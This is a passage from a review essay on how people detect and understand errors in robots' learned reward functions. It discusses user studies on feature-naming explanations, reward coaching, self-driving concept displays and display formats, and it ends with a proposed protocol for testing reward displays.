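| Emphasised only the neglected feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Emphasised it along with others | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Emphasised only other features | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The learned rewards improved significantly more with the sentence than in either of the other conditions (p < 0.001 for both). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range of true rewards, but without the sentence the extra demonstrations made the learned rewards slightly worse.

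The study's evidence on localisation comes from people's answers about what they tried to emphasise. After watching a rollout, they missed the neglected feature in 9 of 24 cases. With no guidance, they mostly tried to emphasise several things at once and missed it in only 4 cases. The rollout instructions were to focus only on what the robot seemed not to understand, and many people seem to have picked the wrong thing. If this is typical, watching the robot before correcting it can be worse than not watching, at least for someone who already knows all the objectives.

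People didn't dislike rollouts, though. One participant found it easier to teach by making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", while another liked hearing "exactly what [the robot] was unsure of". Neither the preferences nor the differences in workload were statistically significant. Participants moved the same arm through the same task in every condition, so being told which feature was in doubt could save them some thought but not much physical effort.

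### The gain depended on how the software used the demonstrations

The software also learned differently in the condition where it named the laptop. It assumed that people had attended closely to the laptop in the new demonstrations and hardly at all to anything else, and it assumed the opposite about the earlier demonstrations. It therefore learned the laptop weight mostly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mostly from the earlier ones. In the other two conditions, it treated all the demonstrations alike.

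When the researchers removed this special weighting from the explanation condition, the average change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore provides good evidence that a sentence combined with weighting helps, but not that the sentence alone does. With only 12 people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the sentence.

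Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the software has told people which feature is in doubt, because otherwise what they were attending to is unknown. This is reasonable, since people emphasised the named feature in 23 of 24 cases. But the software identifies the doubtful feature before telling anyone, so a robot that applied the weighting without telling people might do nearly as well, though its assumption about their attention would be wrong more often.

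A stronger reason to use the sentence and the weighting together is that people who focused on one feature became less consistent about the others. When the robot asked about distance from people, for example, participants' average distances from the laptop were spread 3.4 times as widely as with no guidance. Software that gave every part of these demonstrations equal weight could learn from variation caused by inattention.

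The sentence was also ambiguous about what kind of answer the robot needed. It hardly changed the average distance from the laptop, which was 0.380 on the study's scale, compared with 0.378 with no guidance and 0.360 after a rollout. But the distances varied much more between participants. Some thought they were being asked how to work at a safe distance from the laptop, and moved the mug closer to it than they had before. Others kept the mug as far away as possible. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

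The study doesn't test detection, because participants knew from the start that the robot was doing badly. The researchers also kept reminding them of the laptop, so naming it might help someone who had never thought about it more than it helped these participants.

The sentence always named the right feature because the researchers chose the feature themselves instead of relying on the software's diagnosis. Naming the wrong feature could do harm. If the robot neglected the laptop but asked about height above the table, its owner might become careless about the laptop in the new demonstrations. The software would still rely on the old demonstrations for how to treat the laptop, and those caused the error. No participant faced this situation.

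### Asking people to choose instead of demonstrate

A person who neglected the laptop in one set of demonstrations may struggle with it in the next. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues kept the sentence that named the feature, but had people choose between two trajectories instead of moving the robot's arm.

The software picks the question whose answer should give the most information about the reward weights. Suppose the laptop penalty is equally likely to be 0, 2, 5 or 8, and the owner has to choose between the 6-step route past the laptop and the 9-step detour. An owner who never makes mistakes will choose the short route if the penalty is 0 or 2, and the detour if it is 5 or 8. The answer therefore provides 1 bit of information, the most possible for a choice between two options.

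But the earlier demonstrations may have skewed the software's estimates. If it already assigns a 97% probability to one of the two possible penalties, 0 or 2, the same question is expected to provide only 0.19 bits, so the software will probably choose a question about something else. Merker and colleagues address this with an "informed prior", a corrected set of starting probabilities. The software keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near 0. In simulations, the true reward after five questions was on average 13.0% higher than with the standard method.

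Another 12 people took part in the user study, which used a simulated arm on a screen. In a 2×2 within-subjects design, everyone tried all four combinations of the prior (informed or not) and the sentence (present or absent). In each condition, they answered ten questions with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with distance from people, or 80 in all per person. The starting demonstrations came from a simulated person and were the same for everyone. The researchers again told participants the four objectives and gave the software the correct list of neglected features.

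The researchers made six predictions, of which four held.

| Prediction | Test result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001 | Yes |
| The sentence improves the learned reward | F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001 | Yes |
| The sentence makes questions easier to answer | F(1,11) = 15.31, p = 0.002 | Yes |
| The sentence makes the purpose of questions clearer | F(1,11) = 6.66, p = 0.026 | Yes |
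| The sentence helps people feel they can express what the robot needs to learn | F(1,11) = 2.96, p = 0.113 | No |
| People prefer having the sentence | χ²(3) = 4.30, p = 0.231 | No |

The informed prior and the sentence worked about equally well on their own, and each increased the benefit of the other (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The average gain from having both rather than neither was 5.84 times the standard deviation of people's gains, so the gain was very consistent across people, though not necessarily large. Everyone started from the same faulty reward, which removed one source of variation.

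Unlike in the May study, the sentence significantly reduced workload, from 24.7 to 17.6 without the informed prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with it. People don't have to move an arm to answer a question, so simplifying the decision can make more difference to the total effort. Compared with the May participants who had heard an explanation, those in October reported much lower physical demand (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100) and lower overall workload, though the difference in overall workload was not significant.

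The October results don't show how much of the benefit came from better answers, because the sentence also changes how the software interprets a choice. The software interprets a choice as if the person considered every feature when the sentence is absent, and only the named feature when it is present. The paper doesn't report a check like the one in May that separated the effect of the sentence from that of the weighting.

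This assumption can be wrong if people don't follow the instruction. Suppose the owner's laptop penalty is 2. They are told to focus on the laptop but still care about speed, so they choose the short route (−8 against −9). The software treats the choice as based only on the laptop, and therefore as evidence that they like the robot to pass it. One participant said they weren't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", so this confusion may be common. It can't have been too damaging in the experiment, since people's answers still led to better rewards with the sentence.

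Following the instruction perfectly causes a different problem. In simulations where one feature was neglected, rewards learned with the sentence improved at first, then got worse as the number of questions grew. The answers showed that the laptop mattered, but not how much compared with the other features. Participants answered only ten questions per task, so the study can't show whether this decline also happens with real people. The researchers suggest gradually adding features for people to consider, but they haven't tested whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

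A correct name can also give people the wrong idea of what the robot measures. In a separate demonstration, a real robot arm carried a knife around a kitchen, and the software measured "distance to stove" from the centre of the cooktop. The arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score as fairly far away. An owner told that the robot was uncertain about its "distance to stove" would probably think of the distance to the edge.

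### When the robot corrects the person

In both 2026 studies, the person knew what the robot should do and the robot had to learn it. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) reversed these roles. Its method assumes that the robot has the complete, correct reward, and that a person who acts badly is planning sensibly for an incomplete one.

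Suppose one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100. If a person heads for the 10 points, the software infers that they probably don't know about the 100. In general, the software works out how a person would act under each incomplete version of the reward and finds the one that best matches their actions. It then simulates what would happen if they learned about one more part of the reward, and tells them about the part that would help the most.

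The researchers tested the method with 26 university participants, who played a colour version of Sudoku with a Sawyer robot. The person and the robot each filled three rows of a 6×6 board with coloured blocks. No colour could appear twice in the same row or next to itself, even diagonally. If someone was about to place a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot interrupted. It warned one group only that the move would lead to failure, while for another group it also explained which rule the players would eventually have to break. People who made no such mistakes heard no warnings and formed a third group.

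Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning then made the game unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and report no test of it, but a Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.02. Comments from people who heard only the warning suggest that they hadn't believed the robot. Of the two who heard the reason and still made the game unsolvable, one hadn't taken in the warning and the other had started to treat the robot as an opponent.

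People who heard the reason also rated the robot as more helpful than people who heard only the warning (p < 0.009). They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent (p = 0.225). Tabrez and colleagues still count their prediction about intelligence as confirmed, because the ratings were higher than in the group that heard no warnings. That comparison is weak, because people were in that group because they played well, and they never saw the robot spot a mistake. Ratings of sociability did not differ significantly.

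None of these measures shows whether people understood the reward better. Sanneman and Shah cited the study's ratings in 2021 while arguing that the field had no comprehensive way to assess such understanding. Participants had learned the rules and practised on small puzzles before playing, so their mistakes probably came from not looking far enough ahead rather than from not knowing a rule. The experiment therefore shows that giving people a reason can persuade them to change a move, but it is weaker evidence that the robot corrected a misunderstanding of the reward.

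The method also needs much more computation as rewards gain parts. A reward with n parts has 2ⁿ possible versions, depending on which parts are missing, so 3 parts give 8 versions but 30 give over a billion. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes a later method that runs faster and handles larger problems. Those improvements don't show whether people learn more from the explanations.

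A robot whose own reward is misspecified could make matters worse by correcting people. Suppose the coffee robot, which gives laptops no weight, sees its owner carry a cup along the 9-step detour to protect the laptop. Under the 2019 method, the robot considers only what might be missing from the owner's reward, not whether the owner cares about something the robot ignores. It might conclude that the owner doesn't know that extra steps reduce the reward. It would then advise the owner to take the shorter route past the laptop, and explain why.

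## How should a reward be explained to people who are not experts?

A guest in the coffee robot's kitchen needs to know less about the robot's reward than the person who teaches it or the inspector who decides whether it is safe to sell. Much of the advice on designing displays for these different people comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Some of this advice is based on experiments, though few of them were about rewards. The rest is based on theory or only on the writers' judgement.

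### Start with what the person has to do

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes a way to decide what an explanation should contain. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, whose three levels are perceiving the relevant things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Under SAFE-AI, a designer works out what information a particular user needs at each level, chooses explanations that provide it, and tests whether users have learned it.

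The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is an established procedure for such tests. Researchers freeze a task partway through, ask the person about the situation and compare the answers with what was actually happening. Some evidence supports the procedure, as earlier experiments found that situation awareness correlated with performance and with how often people made errors. The framework is a theory, and designers still have to judge what each user needs.

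For the coffee robot, a designer might fill it in like this.

| User | Perceive | Comprehend | Project | Possible display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Where the robot is heading, and whether it has noticed them | Why it is slowing down or turning | Whether it will pass close to them | An arrow projected on the floor, or a short spoken warning |
| Teacher | Which features the robot has learned and which it is unsure about | Why it took route A instead of route B | What it will do in a room it hasn't seen | A sentence naming the doubtful feature, and sample runs |
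| Safety reviewer | Every feature and weight | Which trade-offs the weights imply | In which rooms the robot's best route would be unacceptable | The full list of weights, and the worst routes software can find |

A bystander can't change the reward, so a list of weights would only give them more to read. A reviewer needs the whole list, because a summary can easily leave out a feature that the reward ignores. But a reviewer could answer every question about the robot correctly and still approve a bad reward, so the designer must also make sure the reviewer knows what the robot's users want and can compare the reward with it.

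### A display on a real car revealed a missing input

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of this approach so far. The car's planner had learned a reward from 80 hours of expert human driving. At each step, it scored 146 possible trajectories and took the one with the highest reward. The researchers rebuilt the last part of the network to calculate the reward from named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and showed the probability of each concept on the dashboard. The driver could see which concepts the reward was based on, but not their weights.

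On a private track, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the display showed a probability below 1% for "close to cyclist". After noticing this, the safety driver began to hand over control at lower speeds. The researchers later found that a separate emergency system had stopped the car. The planner received no information about cyclists and had been choosing trajectories that would have hit one.

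This is the closest case in the literature to an owner discovering that the coffee robot ignores laptops. Watching the car would have suggested that it handled cyclists well, but the display gave a reason to doubt that. However, the driver was a professional, and the researchers had put cyclists on the list of concepts. The low reading could also have been a display error, since on average only 23% of the display's positive classifications were correct. The driver's suspicion happened to be right, but one case can't show how often such suspicions would be right.

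Kenny and colleagues also ran an online SAGAT experiment with clips from public roads in Las Vegas. Of the 99 people in the analysis, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead, which gave them something to read without explaining the planner. Half of the 12 main clips showed surprising behaviour, such as stopping for no visible reason. After each clip, the screen went blank and participants answered six two-choice questions.

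The table gives the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the group that saw the concepts.

| Level | Type of question | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What information is the car using? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

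All three differences for surprising clips were significant. If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.61 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about two thirds of the time. The advantage was largest for perception, perhaps because people could read some of those answers off the display.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that the concepts did no significant harm in ordinary situations. The difference in comprehension (−0.51) is not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it is not small, and without the correction its p-value would be about 0.01. The display may have made normal driving harder to understand, which would be a problem if it led people to suspect faults that weren't there.

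Another problem is that, for safety, a person drove the car in the clips. The researchers picked moments when the driving resembled what the planner would do, but the explanations still didn't describe the real cause of what participants saw. The experiment measured understanding and prediction, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the planner's reward was wrong.

### How much detail can a display leave out?

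People understand rewards better from complete lists than from most other displays, but they also find them more work. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to consider this when deciding how much to explain and how often. Their advice draws on both experiments and theories of limited mental capacity.

Sanneman and colleagues grouped features using the Information Bottleneck method, which quantifies this trade-off. Raising β, the penalty on complexity, produces fewer, broader groups.

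When the coffee robot's weights are rounded to the nearest 5, steps and laptop both become 0, while person stays at −10. Merging steps with the laptop then loses no information about the rounded reward, and the formula favours this merge for any β between 0 and 1. When β is above 1, the penalty for detail outweighs its benefit, and everything goes into one group. Without rounding, the formula doesn't favour merging steps with the laptop, because it accounts only for whether the weights −1, 0 and −10 differ, not by how much. The researchers therefore also measured distortion, which takes the size of errors into account.

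In their experiments, greater distortion was associated with poorer understanding, and greater complexity with higher workload. They therefore suggest that a designer decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding level of complexity, and choose the grouping with the least distortion at that level. Experimental evidence supports the links between these quantities, but the procedure is only a proposal. Complexity predicted workload too loosely for a designer to set a precise limit, and the participants never had to find an error.

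Merging any features is risky when the explanation is for a reviewer. For example, a designer might combine laptop and person into "things to keep clear of" and display the average of the two weights. The table shows what a reviewer would then see for five different rewards.

| Laptop weight | Person weight | "Things to keep clear of" | What is wrong with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10 | −7.5 | Nothing |
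| 0 | −10 | −5 | It ignores laptops |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | It protects people no more than laptops |
| −10 | 0 | −5 | It ignores people |
| −15 | 0 | −7.5 | It ignores people |

Three of the faulty rewards have identical displays. A reviewer who worked out that the average should be −7.5 could tell that they were wrong, but not whether the robot would spill coffee on a laptop or on a child. The last faulty reward is just as dangerous, but its display is the same as the correct reward's.

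Minimising distortion doesn't solve this, because distortion measures how well a display matches the robot's reward, not how well it separates good rewards from bad ones. A safer rule for reviewers is to keep two features apart whenever users would want them to have different weights. This rule is inferred from the example, and nobody has tested it on people. The designer could still give the owner a shorter summary, as long as the reviewer has checked the full list.

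### More trust is not always better

Sanneman and Shah recommend that explanations calibrate trust rather than simply increase it, so that people rely on a system as much as they should. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) found that trust generally rose when robots communicated what they had learned, although studies measured trust in different ways. The review counts this rise as a benefit, but more trust would harm the owner of a coffee robot that ignores laptops.

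Kenny and colleagues' safety driver is a better example of success, because the display made the driver more cautious about a planner that deserved caution. Average trust ratings would not show whether caution was deserved, so researchers need to test whether people trust faulty rewards less than sound ones, preferably by observing what they do. For example, researchers could record how often an owner lets the robot carry coffee through a room with a laptop in it.

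### Should a robot use a screen, speech or touch?

Two earlier experiments in Habibian and colleagues' review tested how well people find errors. In a 2019 study by Struckmeier and colleagues, people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused speech than after longer explanations. In a 2020 study by Diehl and colleagues, people judged whether simulated trajectories were correct. They misjudged trajectories equally often with a flat screen and with augmented reality, which draws virtual objects over the user's view of the room, but they preferred augmented reality.

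Neither experiment is specifically about rewards. Later work on rewards fits the advice to be brief. In the 2026 studies by Merker and colleagues, people taught a robot better when one sentence named the doubtful feature, although how the software weighted their input also mattered. But a short explanation works only if it mentions the right thing. For example, "I avoid people and take short routes" is brief and accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find the laptop error.

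Habibian and colleagues also recommend matching the channel to the information, with visual displays for continuous information, such as a planned route, and sound or vibration for occasional alerts. This advice rests partly on experiments with other interfaces and partly on the reviewers' judgement. They caution that extra channels can confuse people and even reduce trust if designers combine them badly.

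They tested some of these ideas with 12 people who taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The robot learned by copying its teachers' actions, so it had no reward to explain. In one condition, people only watched the robot move. In the others, they also found out its next target and whether it was confident, either from a monitor or from an augmented-reality headset and a wristband that squeezed when the robot was unsure.

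With either display, people always knew which chair leg the robot was working on, which is unsurprising because both displays marked where the robot was going. Without a display, they were wrong 35% of the time and sometimes corrected a movement the robot hadn't been trying to make. The robot placed the legs most accurately when people used the headset and wristband, but people liked the monitor best, partly because the headset was heavy. The study can't separate the effect of the headset from that of the wristband.

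The coffee robot's owner might therefore benefit from a short alert while the robot is working and a list of its reward weights to read later on a phone. A wristband can signal that the robot is unsure, but it can't show that the robot is certain and wrong about the weight it gives the laptop.

### Letting people choose their own format isn't enough

People prefer different kinds of explanation. Merker and colleagues' participants split evenly between watching the robot and reading a sentence. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) tested whether people also perform best with the format they prefer.

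Seventeen people directed a simulated car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. In the main tasks, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants that an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day or the radio station, meant the suggestion was wrong. They counted how often people followed wrong suggestions.

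People followed bad advice significantly less often when explanations were written as sentences than when they were shown as saliency maps (p < 0.01). On average, they also ranked sentences highest, followed by saliency maps and then decision trees. But about 20% preferred decision trees to saliency maps, more than a quarter performed best with a format other than sentences, and some performed worst with the format they liked most.

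Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that systems need to personalise explanations, and that following people's preferences could make their decisions worse. The second conclusion has better support than the first, because each person used each format in only about three of the main tasks, and a few lucky decisions could determine which format seemed best for them. To justify personalisation, researchers would have to retest the same people and see whether their best format stayed the same.

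The results may also favour sentences because people only had to spot an irrelevant reason, which is easy when it is in plain words. When two of the same researchers tested prediction in 2024, a decision tree did better than simplified text. For a robot's reward, a sensible compromise would be to show the display that works best for the task by default and let users add others without removing it, though this is a judgement that neither study tested.

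Narayan instead addresses these differences by grouping people who are learning a robot's policy by learning style. The same work adapts two classroom techniques, asking learners to explain their beliefs about the robot and showing them examples of behaviour that would be wrong for it. These examples seem well suited to detecting reward errors because users can compare the robot's behaviour with them. However, the study tested whether people could predict the robot's policy, not whether they could find a fault in it.

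### How to test a display before relying on it

There is no standard test for a reward display. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on a seminar about explainable AI in general, where participants stressed the need for standardised metrics and worked on experiment designs other researchers could reuse. The protocol below is an inference from the studies of rewards, specifications and robot explanations, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

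1. **Define the job.** Write down who will use the display, what the robot is supposed to do and which mistakes would matter. Recruit people like the intended users, and give them this description.
2. **Mix sound and faulty rewards.** Use about equal numbers in random order, without telling participants how many are faulty. Include missing features, weights of 0, weights of the wrong size and reversed signs. Use planning software to check that each fault leads to bad behaviour in at least one realistic room, and include some faults that don't show in the behaviour participants see.
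3. **Include a control group with no explanation.** Assign people at random to see the same rooms and robot behaviour with or without the reward display. A third group could see unrelated information, such as the robot's speed, to check whether having more to read changes people's answers.
4. **Ask the same questions about every reward.** Is it sound or faulty? How sure are you, from 50% to 100%? If it is faulty, which part is wrong? What will the robot do in this new room? Don't tell people whether they were right until the end.
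5. **Test enough people.** If each person judged one faulty reward, researchers would need roughly 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in detection from 50% to 70%. They could manage with fewer if each person judged several rewards. A dozen participants can reveal a confusing label, but they can't show that a display is safe to rely on.
6. **Score detection, localisation and confidence separately.** Among answers given with about 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Record workload too, but don't let good ratings make up for missed faults.
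7. **Decide in advance what counts as a pass.** The display should help people tell faulty rewards from sound ones, not just make them object more often. Suppose people without it flag 5 of 10 faulty rewards and 2 of 10 sound ones, while people with it flag 9 and 7. The display catches four more faults, but d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.76, so it fails.
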